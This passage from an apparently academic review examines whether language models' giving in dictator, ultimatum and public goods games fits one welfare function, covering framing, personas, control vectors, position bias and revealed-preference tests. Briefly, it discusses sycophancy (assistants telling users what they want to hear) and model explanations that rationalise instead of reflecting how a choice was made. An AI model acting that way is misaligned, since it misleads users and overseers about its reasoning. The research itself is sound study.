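These changes are weaker evidence of inconsistency than they look, because only the adviser's prompt gives the model a goal, to get a high score for Player A. A union negotiator and a neutral arbitrator can recommend different wages even if they agree on what would be best for everyone, because only the arbitrator is supposed to weigh both sides. Similarly, a model that advises Player A to offer nothing is following its instructions.

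That defence does not apply to the difference between Cook and colleagues' other two prompts, neither of which states a goal. Both Mistral Small models offered far more when cast as Player A than when told that the pot "must be divided between us". The payoffs and the dictator's power are the same in both prompts, but the recipient is a fictional Player B in the first and the user in the second. That should not matter to an impartial chooser.

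### Currency exchanges and rent reductions

Cook and colleagues also disguised the dictator game as a business decision, a technique they call prompt masking. In one version, a user returns from Japan with yen and asks what discount to offer an acquaintance or a best friend who wants to buy them. If the buyer refuses, the user can still exchange the yen at full value through a currency service. If the yen are worth $500, a 20% discount costs the user $100 and gives the buyer $100, just as a 20% offer would in a $500 dictator game.

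In other versions, a landlord considers a rent reduction or a trader sells a foreign-exchange position to an institution at a discount. The table compares two of the disguised versions with the adviser's version of the ordinary game, because the published currency prompts also ask for advice. It shows the average percentage given away when the prompt did not ask for a reason, leaving out the effect of the amount at stake.

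| Model | Advice to Player A | Currency exchange | Rent reduction, two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53 | 39 | 22 and 6 |
| Phi 4 | 52 | 53 | 16 and 6 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30 | 16 | 23 and 23 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35 | 13 | 26 and 28 |
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 0 | 13 and 12 |

Cook and colleagues conclude that offers generally move towards zero as the setting becomes more anonymous and less like dividing a sum. OLMo 2 fits that description well, with an average discount of at most 11% in the foreign-exchange version. But Phi 4 recommended about half in that version, as in the ordinary game, and Gemma gave away more in the rent versions than in any version of the ordinary game. Selling to a best friend instead of an acquaintance made no significant difference for any model whose offers varied.

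Both Llama 4 models recommended no discount in the currency and foreign-exchange versions. The change of role could account for almost all of Scout's drop from the 45% it offered as Player A, because it had already recommended only 1% as an adviser.

The disguised versions of the game also change who has a claim to the money. Nobody has earned the pot in the dictator game, whereas the traveller owns the yen and the landlord has a right to the rent. Someone who thinks windfalls should be shared but property need not be can consistently treat the two cases differently. Such choices would still be evidence against a welfare function that depends only on payoffs, but they would follow a principle.

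Customary prices may also influence the answers. A landlord might take a tenth off the rent, but few people sell currency to an acquaintance at half price, so Gemma's 12% or 13% may reflect what it has learned about rents, not a concern for tenants. In one of the rent versions, the tenant also asks what reduction to expect, which calls for a prediction instead of a choice. A better disguise would keep the windfall and the equal claims, for example by having two colleagues receive an unexpected joint bonus that one of them divides.

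### Biographies and single adjectives

Personas had much less effect on most models. Cook and colleagues took 60 fictional Americans from a public dataset, each with an age, occupation, home town and short character description, and told the models to answer as these people. They collected about 25,000 replies per model. The assigned persona explained 65% of the variation in Gemma's offers but only 1% to 6% for the other six models in the comparison.

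Those percentages measure differences between personas, so they don't capture an effect that all personas share. Gemma also shows such an effect, since it offered nothing without a persona and usually offered something with one. Moving the same biography between the system prompt and the user's message changed its average offer by about 19 percentage points, which is hard to attribute to the character described.

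Ma (2024), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, ran a larger test with GPT-4o and nine open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Phi families. Each model played 10,000 dictator games, each time with a random age, sex, education, income, occupation and Myers–Briggs personality type, among other traits. Ma kept only replies in which the model calculated both payoffs correctly. These made up 96% of GPT-4o's replies and 5% of the smallest Qwen model's.

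None of the demographic traits or personality types significantly changed GPT-4o's gifts. Other models' gifts did change, but not consistently. For example, personas with higher incomes gave more in four of the ten models and less in one. Most of the models' gifts clustered at nothing and at half, whereas human gifts are more spread out.

The situation had more consistent effects than the persona. Eight of the ten models gave more to a stranger they would meet after the game than to one they would not, and six gave more to a friend. A dictator who will meet the recipient later has a reason to care about the recipient's opinion. Neither result fits an impartial function of money, but both could fit a function that includes reputation or gives friends extra weight.

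Ma also let the dictator take money from the other player in some games, which lowered the average transfer in seven models. In those games, both players might start with $100 and the dictator receive another $100. Giving $50 leaves each with $150, whether or not taking is allowed. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula or a concave welfare function, a dictator who would give $50 when taking isn't allowed should therefore still give $50 when it is. A dictator who would otherwise give nothing might take some money once that's allowed. The lower averages could come entirely from such dictators, so they don't rule out a stable function. Comparing the share of $50 gifts with and without the option to take would be a better test.

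Personas that state a value shift a model's choices much more than biographies do. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, changing "generous" to "selfish" in the prompt more than halved a small Llama model's average gift. A secretary in Dallas could be generous or selfish, so her biography gives a model little guidance on how to divide money. Even a strong response to a persona would mainly show that a model can play a part, and would not show what it chooses without a persona.

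### Changing the activations

With open models, researchers can alter the internal activity that leads to the answer instead of changing the prompt. Cook and colleagues did this with control vectors. They wrote pairs of foreign-exchange prompts that differed by only a few words, such as "a rationally optimizing agent" and "a fair and equitable agent", and recorded a model's activations (the numbers its layers compute) for each prompt. They averaged the differences between the paired activations to get a vector pointing from fairness towards self-interest. They then added a multiple of this vector at each step of the model's calculation while it played the ordinary dictator game.

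Positive multiples of the vector moved offers towards zero, and negative multiples moved them towards half. The effect was considerable in the dictator game, even though the vector came from foreign-exchange prompts. It was small in the foreign-exchange game, where most offers were already low. Even Gemma's offers moved towards an equal split when the multiple was extreme.

Success with a control vector shows that one direction in the model's activations can affect offers across two very different descriptions. That direction might represent only a tendency to answer 0.5. The result does not show that the unaltered model ranks outcomes inconsistently, because a control vector changes the model itself.

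Of the four interventions, role and disguise changed choices the most, each by more than 40 percentage points for some models. Biographies changed them the least for every model except Gemma. Control vectors are hard to rank because their effect depends on how large a multiple the researchers choose, and because Cook and colleagues report the results only as graphs.

### Good options, bad options and the order of the list

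A model can respond to irrelevant details and still have a stable underlying ranking of options. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, separated the effects of such details from the underlying ranking for decisions about risk. Their experiment did not involve dividing anything between people, so it does not measure distributive preferences, but the method would work equally well for those.

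Twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose between investment portfolios by answering "A" or "B". Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures its risk. When one portfolio had a higher expected return and lower risk, every model favoured it. The models' rankings also rarely formed cycles, in which one portfolio ranks above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first.

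The models did much worse when the two portfolios were identical. An unbiased model would pick each half the time, but most of the models strongly favoured one. On a scale where 1 means equal treatment, GPT-4o scored 0.009 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.000. Replacing A and B with random labels made no meaningful difference, so an option's position seems to matter more than its letter. This bias is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but it can decide a choice between two options that a model values almost equally.

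Buchanan and Foster removed this bias by presenting each pair in both orders. Let Δu be the model's log-odds of choosing the first option over the second, and Δu′ the same quantity after the options swap places. The part that depends on the options themselves is

Δz = ½ · (Δu − Δu′)

Suppose that coming first adds 2 to an option's log-odds and that a model's preference for (400, 400) over (750, 375) adds 0.5. When (400, 400) comes first, Δu is 2.5 and the model picks it 92% of the time. When it comes second, Δu′ is 1.5 in favor of (750, 375), and the model picks (400, 400) 18% of the time. The formula gives ½ · (2.5 − 1.5) = 0.5, the underlying preference. An experimenter who used only one order would have found a strong preference for either equality or the larger total, depending on the order.

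Even after correcting for order, adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than both originals changed the odds of a model choosing one original over the other. On a scale where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B. If the same happens with distributive choices, a model's preference between an equal and an unequal allocation may depend on which other options are offered. Fair-division experiments would be particularly vulnerable to this because they offer many options.

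GPT-4o usually picked (35, 35) as the fairest allocation, although (45, 40) would have given both recipients more. When choosing between portfolios, it never favoured a plainly worse one, so a general inability to recognise better options is unlikely to explain its choice of (35, 35). More likely, the word "fairest" led it to look for equal numbers.

### Recognition, approval or training?

A model could give a fair-looking answer because it recognises a famous experiment. Cook and colleagues found references to game theory and behavioural economics in the models' written reasoning. They report that the disguises seemed to work partly by steering models away from that literature. But the disguises also changed who owned the money, so the lower offers alone cannot confirm this.

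Models that recognise the game don't always share. Phi 4 cited the offers that people commonly accept and gave about half, while Gemma cited rational self-interest and gave nothing. Textbooks include both answers, giving about half as an experimental result and giving nothing as a theoretical prediction, so something other than recognition must determine which one a model reproduces.

Researchers disagree about how to test models that may recognize a game. Some use unfamiliar or disguised games so that a model can't repeat a published answer. George Gui and Olivier Toubia instead recommended in 2023 that experimenters tell the model exactly what they are varying, because its answers may otherwise depend on assumptions the experimenters didn't specify. Running the same game both ways would show how much the method affects the results.

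Another explanation is that models give the answer they have learned people approve of. Cook and colleagues cite an experiment by Aadesh Salecha and colleagues in which GPT-4 described its personality more flatteringly when it could infer that someone was assessing it. They also cite work by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues on sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to tell users what they want to hear.

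Cook and colleagues' results allow a rough test of whether models share to please the user. If they do, they should offer more when the user is the recipient than when Player B is. Phi 4 did (54% against 45%), as did Llama 4 Maverick (20% against 2%). But both Mistral Small models and both reasoning versions of Phi 4 offered clearly less to the user than to Player B, so pleasing the recipient is a poor general explanation. Models might still choose what looks fair to whoever reads the answer. Experimenters could test this by varying whether the prompt suggests that anyone will judge the answer.

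Training on human feedback could produce this kind of approval-seeking. Developers have people compare a model's replies, then adjust the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. The title of *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) states a version of this hypothesis. If it holds in the dictator game, a base model, which has only learned to predict text, should match the spread of human gifts more closely than its fine-tuned version, which should more often give the amount people consider right.

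None of the dictator-game experiments discussed so far compares a base model with its fine-tuned version. The closest comparison is between the ordinary Phi 4 and two versions given further training in reasoning. When the prompt addressed the models directly, the two reasoning versions offered 36% and 34%, compared with 54% for the ordinary Phi 4. When the prompt cast them as Player A, all three offered between 44% and 47%. Later training can evidently change how much a model shares, though here it did so only under some prompts, and the training concerned mathematics and logic more than fairness.

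Buchanan and Foster showed more directly that training can install an economic preference. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to have a risk-aversion parameter of 0.0045, then estimated it at 0.00456 from new menus. The training also penalised favouring an option because of its position, and that bias almost disappeared. A developer could presumably install an aversion to inequality in the same way. But their result does not establish that human feedback created the preferences that commercial models already have.

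*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) attributes GPT-4o's behaviour in ultimatum games to human-feedback training because it did not depend on the phrasing. In a small test, another model rewrote the instructions for games with greedy proposers, and acceptance rates changed by no more than two points. The conclusion is premature, because a tendency learned from ordinary text would be just as stable. Ma's results also complicate the training explanation, since many fine-tuned models often gave nothing, which most people would not approve of.

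These explanations are compatible. A model may recognise the dictator game, recall both the selfish and the equal answer, and give the equal one because human feedback rewarded answers like it. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to test the base and fine-tuned versions of one model on both a famous game and an unfamiliar game with the same payoffs. Even the base model should answer the two games differently if recognition matters, and fine-tuning should change the answers to both if human feedback matters.

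### Can a model's reasons settle the question?

Asking a model why it shared is an unreliable way to learn how it decided. Ma warns that developers optimise language models to write convincing text, so an explanation may be a rationalisation that has little to do with how the model reached its answer.

In Cook and colleagues' persona experiment, Mistral Small 3.1, answering as an accountant called Kathleen, offered 45% and wrote "As an experienced accountant, I value fairness and balance in my decisions." When it answered as Player A, without the accountant persona, it offered almost the same share. The persona changed the stated reason much more than the offer, so the stated reason probably did not produce the offer.

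Asking for a reason can also change the choice. In the currency exchange, it lowered OLMo 2's average discount by 21 percentage points, while in the ordinary dictator game it raised Mistral Small 3.1's offer by 6. The prompt listed the reason before the number, so a model that followed this order could use its reason when choosing the number. That may have improved the answer, but it means the explanation goes with a different answer from the one the model gives when it doesn't explain itself.

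Ma compared the wording of the models' explanations with the size of their gifts. Words about belonging, such as "our" and "friends", were linked to larger gifts in nine of the ten models, and words for positive emotion in eight. No other category that psychologists associate with compassion or empathy was linked to larger gifts in more than four models. Einwiller and colleagues found that DeepSeek used more words such as "because" and "therefore" when it split the money equally, and they interpret this as a sign of deeper reasoning. The difference could equally reflect how many justifications for equal splits appear in ordinary writing.

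### People respond to framing too

A defender of the models can reply that people are inconsistent in similar ways. In experiments that Cook and colleagues cite, people gave less as the social distance between the players grew. People also give less when they can also take, as did most of Ma's models. If such effects showed that a chooser has no distributive preferences, most people would have none either.

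This reply rebuts the charge that the models are uniquely incoherent. It doesn't support the claim that one function of the payoffs describes their choices, because the same evidence counts against that claim for people. Many human framing effects also involve something that could reasonably matter, such as who earned the money or whether the players know each other, whereas replacing "BTC" with "Bitcoin" changes only the name.

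Whether to average over a framing effect therefore depends on its cause. Averaging over the order of the options or over neutral rewordings is sensible, because neither is a good reason to choose differently. Averaging over windfalls and earned money would be a mistake, because it can hide how a model treats each. For example, a model that gives away half of a windfall but none of the money it has earned gives away 25% on average, though it doesn't give 25% in either case.

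## Can one welfare function account for the choices?

A welfare function can describe a language model's choices even if the model never calculates one. The model only has to choose as if it maximised a single function of the payoffs, so that someone who knows the function can predict its choices in a new task. The weak claim is that some such function exists, and the strong claim is that the function is also impartial and gives extra weight to the worse off. Evidence for the weak claim is fairly easy to get and easy to mistake for evidence for the strong one.

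### Do the choices maximise anything?

Economists test the weak form with the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Suppose a dictator chooses from two budgets. In the first, she has $10, and each dollar she gives becomes $3 for the recipient. She gives $1, so the payoffs are (9, 3), with her own first. In the second, she has $20, and each dollar she gives becomes 50 cents. She gives $16, so the payoffs are (4, 8).

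No function that rises with both payoffs can explain both choices. From the first budget, she chose (9, 3) when she could have had (7, 9) by giving $3. Since (7, 9) is better for both players than (4, 8), a function that explains her choice must rank (9, 3) above (4, 8). From the second budget, she chose (4, 8) when she could have had (12, 4) by giving $8. Since (12, 4) is better for both than (9, 3), it must also rank (4, 8) above (9, 3).

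Under the general definition, as in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026), a choice is directly revealed preferred to any alternative that would have cost no more at the same prices. In the first budget, a dollar for the recipient costs the dictator a third of a dollar, so (4, 8) would have cost her 4 + 8/3, or $6.67 of her $10. In the second budget it costs $2, so (9, 3) would have cost $15 of her $20. These preferences can also form a chain through several choices. GARP fails if a chain shows that choice A is preferred to choice B, but A would have cost less than her budget when she chose B.

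Under Afriat's theorem, which the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967, a set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function ranks each choice at least as high as every other option within the budget for that choice.

Passing the test is weak evidence of fairness. A dictator who always keeps everything passes. So does one who always gives away half. In the example, that dictator chooses (5, 15) and (10, 5), and neither allocation was affordable on the other budget. The concavity of the function in the theorem also adds little information. Choices from straight budget lines can never reveal a lack of concavity, so if any increasing function fits the choices, a concave one does too. Even 0.99 × own payoff + 0.01 × other's payoff counts as concave, and it gives no priority to the worse off.

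To check for impartiality, a researcher can add the mirror image of every choice to the data and run the test again. An impartial function that picks (x, y) from one budget must pick (y, x) when the two players' positions are reversed. The dictator who always gives half still passes, but one who keeps all $10 of the first budget fails. The mirror image of her choice, (10, 0), is (0, 10), and each of these allocations would have cost only a third of the budget from which she supposedly chose the other.

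### A separate weight on one's own payoff

Most people who play dictator games favour themselves, so economists usually fit a function that allows for this. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, had 76 Berkeley students choose from 50 budgets each by moving a pointer on a graph. Most of the students came close to satisfying GARP. The researchers then fitted a function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES) to each student's choices. It is the isoelastic function with a weight ω, between 0 and 1, on the chooser's own payoff:

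U = [ω · own^(1 − ε) + (1 − ω) · other's^(1 − ε)]^(1/(1 − ε))

The outer exponent doesn't affect the ranking of allocations. It converts the score into the equal payoff that would be just as good. The function is impartial only if ω is 0.5. With ω = 0.735 and ε = 0.67, which are typical estimates for people, 750 for oneself and 375 for the other player is as good as about 630 each. If the two payoffs are exchanged, the equivalent falls to about 460 each. Two players who both have this function therefore rank the two allocations in opposite orders, so they don't share a single welfare ranking.

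The weight ω does not make ε meaningless, and it does not make predictions worse as long as it stays the same. A spectator has no payoff of their own, so ω drops out, but the same ε should still describe how they divide money between two strangers. *Individual Preferences for Giving* (Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 2007), the published version, included budgets for three people for a similar reason, to separate giving from trade-offs between other people's payoffs.

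The 2005 results are also a reason not to expect one function to fit a whole population. Of the 76 students, 20 always kept everything, two always maximised the total and two nearly always equalised. Most of the others fell between these extremes, although a significant majority cared more about raising the total than reducing the gap.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave similar budgets to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, and told it to act as a human decision maker. In each of 25 rounds, it divided 100 points between itself and another player, and the value of a point changed between rounds. The researchers repeated the 25 rounds 100 times.

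In 81 of the 100 runs, the model never violated GARP, whereas 99.9% of simulated players who chose at random did. On a consistency score where 1 is perfect, the model averaged 0.997 and people 0.967. (A score of 0.95 means that the choices become consistent once one ignores any alternative that would have saved less than 5% of the budget.)

Chen and colleagues' estimates for GPT-3.5 come close to a mild, impartial welfare function. The model's own-payoff weight was 0.512, compared with 0.735 for people, and its ε was 0.48, compared with 0.67. With GPT-3.5's values, the model would give about 47% of a fixed sum, 75% if the recipient got three times the gift and 22% if the recipient got a third of it. Always giving half would have produced an ε of 1, so the estimates don't fit a simple halving rule.

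The pattern did not hold when the wording changed slightly. The original prompts gave prices in the form "1 point = X units". When Chen and colleagues used "Y points = 1 unit" for the same budgets, the average score fell to 0.698, and 88% of runs scored below 0.9. Offering 11 allocations instead of the whole budget line lowered the original average to 0.871. The choices in both versions were too inconsistent for the researchers to estimate ω and ε.

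Chen and colleagues say one cause may be that phrases such as "50-50 split" are common in text, so the model may fall back on the midpoint when a task is unfamiliar. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that put exactly 50 points on each side would pass GARP at any prices. The habit could cause failures only if the model followed it on some budgets and not on others. Still, Dodivers and Rafaï found that ChatGPT-3.5 tended toward 50%, whereas the same model behaved like a mild prioritarian in another experiment.

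Bauer, Liebich and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding GPT's hidden "rationality" of cooperation*, made a bolder claim about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models played a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. Both players get 30 if both cooperate and 10 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the other gets 5. In each of its 200 replies, a model had to give its move as first player, its moves as second player after cooperation and after defection, and its estimates of how likely a human partner was to cooperate after each move.

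The researchers interpreted the replies with Charness and Rabin's two-person formula, in which ρ is the weight a player puts on the partner's payoff when ahead and σ the weight when behind. They required both weights to be zero or more. Answering cooperation with cooperation instead of defecting changes the payoffs from (50, 5) to (30, 30). This lowers the player's payoff by 20 and raises the partner's by 25, so it requires a ρ of at least 4/9. Answering defection with cooperation requires a σ of at least 1/9. The formula could account for 97% of GPT-4's replies and 84.5% of GPT-3.5's, but only 79.2% of people's. Bauer and colleagues concluded that GPT "hyper-rationally aims to maximize social welfare", with some concern for its own payoff.

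However, the formula could also account for 72.5% of randomly generated replies. Bauer and colleagues chose ρ and σ separately for each of the eight possible combinations of moves, so the responses to the partner fitted automatically. Only the first move could fail to fit, given the model's stated expectations. They describe the result as a model with only two parameters, but they used eight pairs of values for GPT-3.5 and seven for GPT-4. When GPT-4 always cooperated, they assigned it a ρ of 1, which means a player who is ahead puts no weight on their own payoff. For other answers to the same prompt, they assigned a ρ as low as 0.

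A single impartial welfare function is harder to fit to the choices. A player maximizing an isoelastic function with equal weights always cooperates if its partner cooperates, and also cooperates if its partner defects when ε is below about 1.8. GPT-4 chose to cooperate in both cases in 64% of its replies. In another 29%, it matched its partner's move in both cases, which fits a higher ε. In 34% of its replies, GPT-3.5 defected after cooperation and cooperated after defection, which no ε allows. The welfare interpretation is therefore reasonable for GPT-4 in this game, at least if its ε may vary from reply to reply, but poor for GPT-3.5.

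### From questionnaires to games

A formula fitted to one task may fail on another. Abels and colleagues tested this with Gemma, Muse and Qwen, using the same utility function for short choice tasks and for games with several rounds. The full function has weights for money (θₘ), inequality (θₑ) and the environmental outcome (θₙ), while θₐ is still the other player's share of θₘ. θₘ, θₙ and the absolute value of θₑ add up to 1, and a negative θₑ means a preference for unequal payoffs. Depending on the weights, the function can be a welfare function or a form of inequity aversion. When θₐ is 0.5, a positive θₑ below half of θₘ gives the poorer player more weight than the richer one, but with θₑ above half of θₘ, a gain for the richer player makes the outcome worse, which violates the Pareto principle.

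The short tasks came from 15 instruments, ten established and five new, with 220 menus in all. They included two-option dictator choices, budget lines, and price lists in which the model could give up tokens for an environmental cause. There were two other games besides the public goods game. In the collective-risk game, both players could lose part of their tokens if their combined contribution was too small. In the common-pool game, both players drew on a shared stock, which paid less when they both took a lot and collapsed if they took too much. All three games lasted one to five rounds, and each player received 10 new tokens every round.

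Because the models might not always choose the best option, Abels and colleagues added five parameters to account for imprecise choices, discounting of later rounds, planning only one round ahead, repeating the last move and choosing at random. For each combination of game, model and persona, they fitted these parameters and the preference weights to 500 scenarios, 100 of which the model played ten times.

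Each of 24 personas specified what the models should value, such as their own payoff, equality, or equality and the environment together. One persona valued nothing, so it had no target weights. For the other 23, the correlation between instructed and estimated weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 in the short tasks. Models can evidently adopt a wide range of welfare functions on request. The average estimates for a few extreme instructions show where results differ between tasks.

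| Instructed weight | Short tasks | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs only (θₘ = 1) | 0.626 | 0.984 |
| Smallest gap only (θₑ = 1) | 0.999 | 0.982 |
| Nothing for the environment (θₙ = 0) | 0.209 | 0.029 |
| Environment only (θₙ = 1) | 0.945 | 0.879, 0.985 and 0.423 |

(The last row lists the public goods, collective-risk and common-pool games in that order.)

When the models were given a persona averse to inequality, that aversion carried over almost perfectly. The short tasks overstated the models' concern for the environment and understated their concern for money, even when the instructions were explicit.

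Without a persona, the disagreement was much larger, with θₐ near 0.5 in the short tasks and near 0 in the games. Because the formula is linear, this difference alone can change the predicted contribution from everything to nothing. When Abels and colleagues used the weights from the short tasks to predict the last round of each game, they underestimated each of the three models' own payoff in all three games.

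Predictions from one game to another went better. The researchers fitted the function in one game, froze every parameter and applied it to the next. They compared it with an ideal planner that knew the persona's instructed weights and hardly ever made a mistake. The frozen function usually predicted the chosen action at least as often as the ideal planner did. The exceptions were predictions of Qwen's play in the common-pool game, and predictions of Muse's contributions to the public good from its common-pool play. The collective-risk game was the best source for predicting the other two. (Abels and colleagues plot these accuracies without listing them, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.)

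This is the best evidence that a single function can predict choices it was not fitted to, but it only partly supports the welfare account. The three games have a lot in common, including scripted partners whose rules the prompt disclosed. The averages also cover 23 personas with very different goals, so much of the predictive success may come from models following the same instruction in two similar games. Without a persona, the function that carried over between games was close to plain self-interest.

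### One function, several functions or a few rules?

The main argument for representing fairness with a welfare function is that two numbers, ω and ε, can summarise hundreds of choices and predict choices about amounts that nobody has tried. For example, they can be used to predict how much a model will give when the multiplier rises from 2 to 3, which a list of sayings about fairness can't do. Random variation in a model's replies doesn't rule out this approach, since people are inconsistent too, and economists still predict their giving reasonably well with CES functions.

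The argument against a single welfare function is that the ε needed to explain a model's choices changes from one experiment to the next. GPT-4o has been tested in more of these experiments than most models. The table shows the ε that an impartial chooser would need to give each of GPT-4o's usual answers.

| GPT-4o's usual answer | ε that allows it |
|---|---|
| Give $50 of $100 as dictator | Any above 0 |
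| Accept $1 of $100 from a proposer | Any |
| Prefer (10, 90) to (15, 15), original instructions | Below about 2.6 |
| Prefer (15, 15) to (10, 90), refined instructions | Above about 2.6 |
| Call (35, 35) fairer than (45, 40) | None |

The first two answers are consistent with almost any value of ε, and the next two contradict each other. Someone defending a single welfare function can reasonably dismiss the last answer because the prompt asked for the "fairest" allocation, not the best. But then they can't count fair-looking answers to such prompts as evidence for a welfare function.

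Each repair of this kind adds parameters to fit. If the weight on one's own payoff depends on whether the model is a player, an adviser or a spectator, there are three weights. If every task also gets its own ε, five tasks need five more parameters. With that many parameters, a welfare function can reproduce the average choice in each task and still fail to predict choices in a sixth.

Simple rules explain some of the same results more directly. A model might divide money equally, give each good to whoever values it most, and look for matching numbers when a prompt mentions fairness. The first rule predicted that most models would divide the money equally even when one recipient had received better goods, which a welfare function would not have predicted. But a list of rules has the same weakness as a list of functions unless it specifies in advance which rule applies to which prompt. No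 one has yet done this for either list, so neither has shown much predictive success across different kinds of task.

### Can any pattern count as maximising welfare?

Someone defending the welfare account could also keep a single function by counting more things as part of the outcome. A model might reject $2 because letting an unfair proposer keep $8 makes the outcome worse than the payoffs alone would. It might split a windfall in half because equal division is itself valuable, and give away more "BTC" than "Bitcoin" because the currency's name is part of the outcome. But if outcomes can include anything, no choice a model makes could be evidence against the welfare account.

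Moral philosophers call a similar move consequentializing. Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Their opponents think, for example, that one should not break a promise even to prevent two other people from breaking theirs. One can consequentialize this view by ranking the outcome in which one breaks one's own promise below the outcome in which the two others break theirs, so that keeping the promise has the best outcome. James Dreier suggested in 1993 that moral theories in general can take this form if the ranking of outcomes may differ from one agent to another. He took this as a reason to care less about the label "consequentialist" and more about whether everyone shares the same ranking. In 2007, Douglas Portmore gave a general method, which is to treat whatever a plausible theory considers relevant to an act's rightness as relevant to the ranking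 of its outcomes.

In his 2011 article "Consequentialize This", Campbell Brown argued that the recipe has limits, because the word "consequentialism" must exclude some theories if it means anything. His definition required that all agents share one ranking, that some act always be permissible, and that verdicts about different sets of options fit together in a certain way. He then described theories that violate each condition.

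Brown's first condition excludes any function with an ω other than 0.5, because such a function ranks outcomes differently for each player. His general strategy of imposing restrictions is just as useful here. Without restrictions, one can score each chosen option 1 and each rejected option 0, and this fails only if the model chooses an option in one menu and rejects it in another. If the wording, the role and the history all count as part of the outcome, no outcome appears in two menus, so the scores always fit. A welfare function that ranks only payoffs can fail, because the same payoffs recur under different descriptions.

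Dreier and Portmore wanted to know how moral theories relate to each other. Matching verdicts after the fact is fine for that purpose, but it is useless for predicting a language model's choices. If a researcher infers the value of an outcome that includes "an unfair proposer kept $8" from the same rejection that the value is meant to explain, it predicts nothing. The researcher may include unfair conduct in the function, but must decide how much it matters before looking at the choices the function is meant to explain.

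### A test that a welfare function could fail

Researchers can test whether one welfare function accounts for the choices by fixing the function in advance and using it, unchanged, to predict choices in new tasks. No published experiment appears to have done this for a single impartial function across menus, roles and games.

The fitting stage could be short. Researchers would first have a model choose, as a spectator, between equal and unequal payoffs for two strangers, using several values of the lower payoff. They would ask which allocation is better, not which is fairer, and avoid amounts used in well-known articles. They would present each pair of allocations in both orders and in several neutral wordings, then estimate ε from the answers. Next, they would use a dictator game with a fixed $10 to estimate the weight on the model's own payoff. They would publish both estimates before going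 further.

Suppose that ε is 1.5. The new menus below separate this function from two simple rules.

| New menu for a spectator | ε = 1.5 | Largest total | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (300, 300) or (600, 250) | Unequal | Unequal | Equal |
| (300, 300) or (600, 150) | Equal | Unequal | Equal |
| (300, 300) or (600, 300) | Unequal | Unequal | Equal |
| (300, 300, 20) or (600, 150, 20) | Equal | Unequal | Equal |
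| (300, 300, 5,000) or (600, 150, 5,000) | Equal | Unequal | Equal |

The last two menus add a third person, whose amount does not depend on the choice. A concave sum must rank the two options the same way in both menus, but a rank-weighted function with weights of 5, 3 and 1 switches to favoring the unequal option when the third person has 5,000.

The next step is to make the model one of the recipients, so that it would get the 600 and a stranger the 150. The prediction then depends on how much the model kept in the dictator game. A model that kept $5 of the $10 weights both payoffs equally and should choose (300, 300). One that kept $6 weights its own payoff about 1.8 times as much as the stranger's and should take the 600. The predicted choice changes at a little under $5.60, so a fairly small difference in the dictator game predicts opposite choices in this task.

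Three-person budgets like those of Fisman and colleagues would allow the same check within a single task. The model could divide 100 tokens among itself, B and C, with each token worth twice as much to B as to C. At ε = 1.5, B should receive about 79 tokens for every 100 that C receives, however many the model keeps for itself. If the model divides tokens between B and C as the function predicts but keeps far more than before, its ε is stable but the weight it gives its own payoff is not.

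Games are the hardest part of the test, given Abels and colleagues' results. Suppose each of two players has 10 tokens, and each token contributed returns 0.5 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner. With ε = 1.5 and equal weights, the best contribution is all 10 tokens if the partner contributes 10, but only about 2.5 if the partner contributes nothing, because giving more would put the partner too far ahead. The function therefore predicts that the model will partly match its partner's contribution, even though the function has no term for reciprocity.

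Predicting choice percentages from a welfare function requires an assumption about noise, and the obvious one can give wrong predictions. Buchanan and Foster point out that some standard models of risky choice cannot identify strong risk aversion, because the differences in utility between options shrink towards zero as risk aversion grows. The raw isoelastic score has the same problem. At a very high ε, its values for (400, 400) and (750, 375) are almost identical, so the predicted choices of a strict egalitarian are almost random. Researchers can avoid this by converting each allocation into the equal payoff per person that the function rates as just as good, which leaves a difference of nearly 25 even at very high ε.

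The researchers also need a standard for failure. They can use menus with only one recipient, such as 300 or 600 for the same person, to measure how often a model picks a plainly worse option by mistake. If it chooses (300, 300) over (600, 300) much more often than it makes such mistakes, no welfare function that satisfies the Pareto principle describes it. On the other menus, the frozen function should predict better than the simple rules. The researchers would also be wise to run the whole procedure on random answers and on a program that always splits equally, since Bauer and colleagues' formula fitted nearly three-quarters of random replies.

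The function will most likely work for some tasks and not others. If it predicts the spectator menus and the three-person budgets but not the public goods game, it describes only how the model divides things among strangers. Someone who wants the same model to negotiate for them would then have to fit another function to negotiations and test it on negotiations that were not used for fitting.
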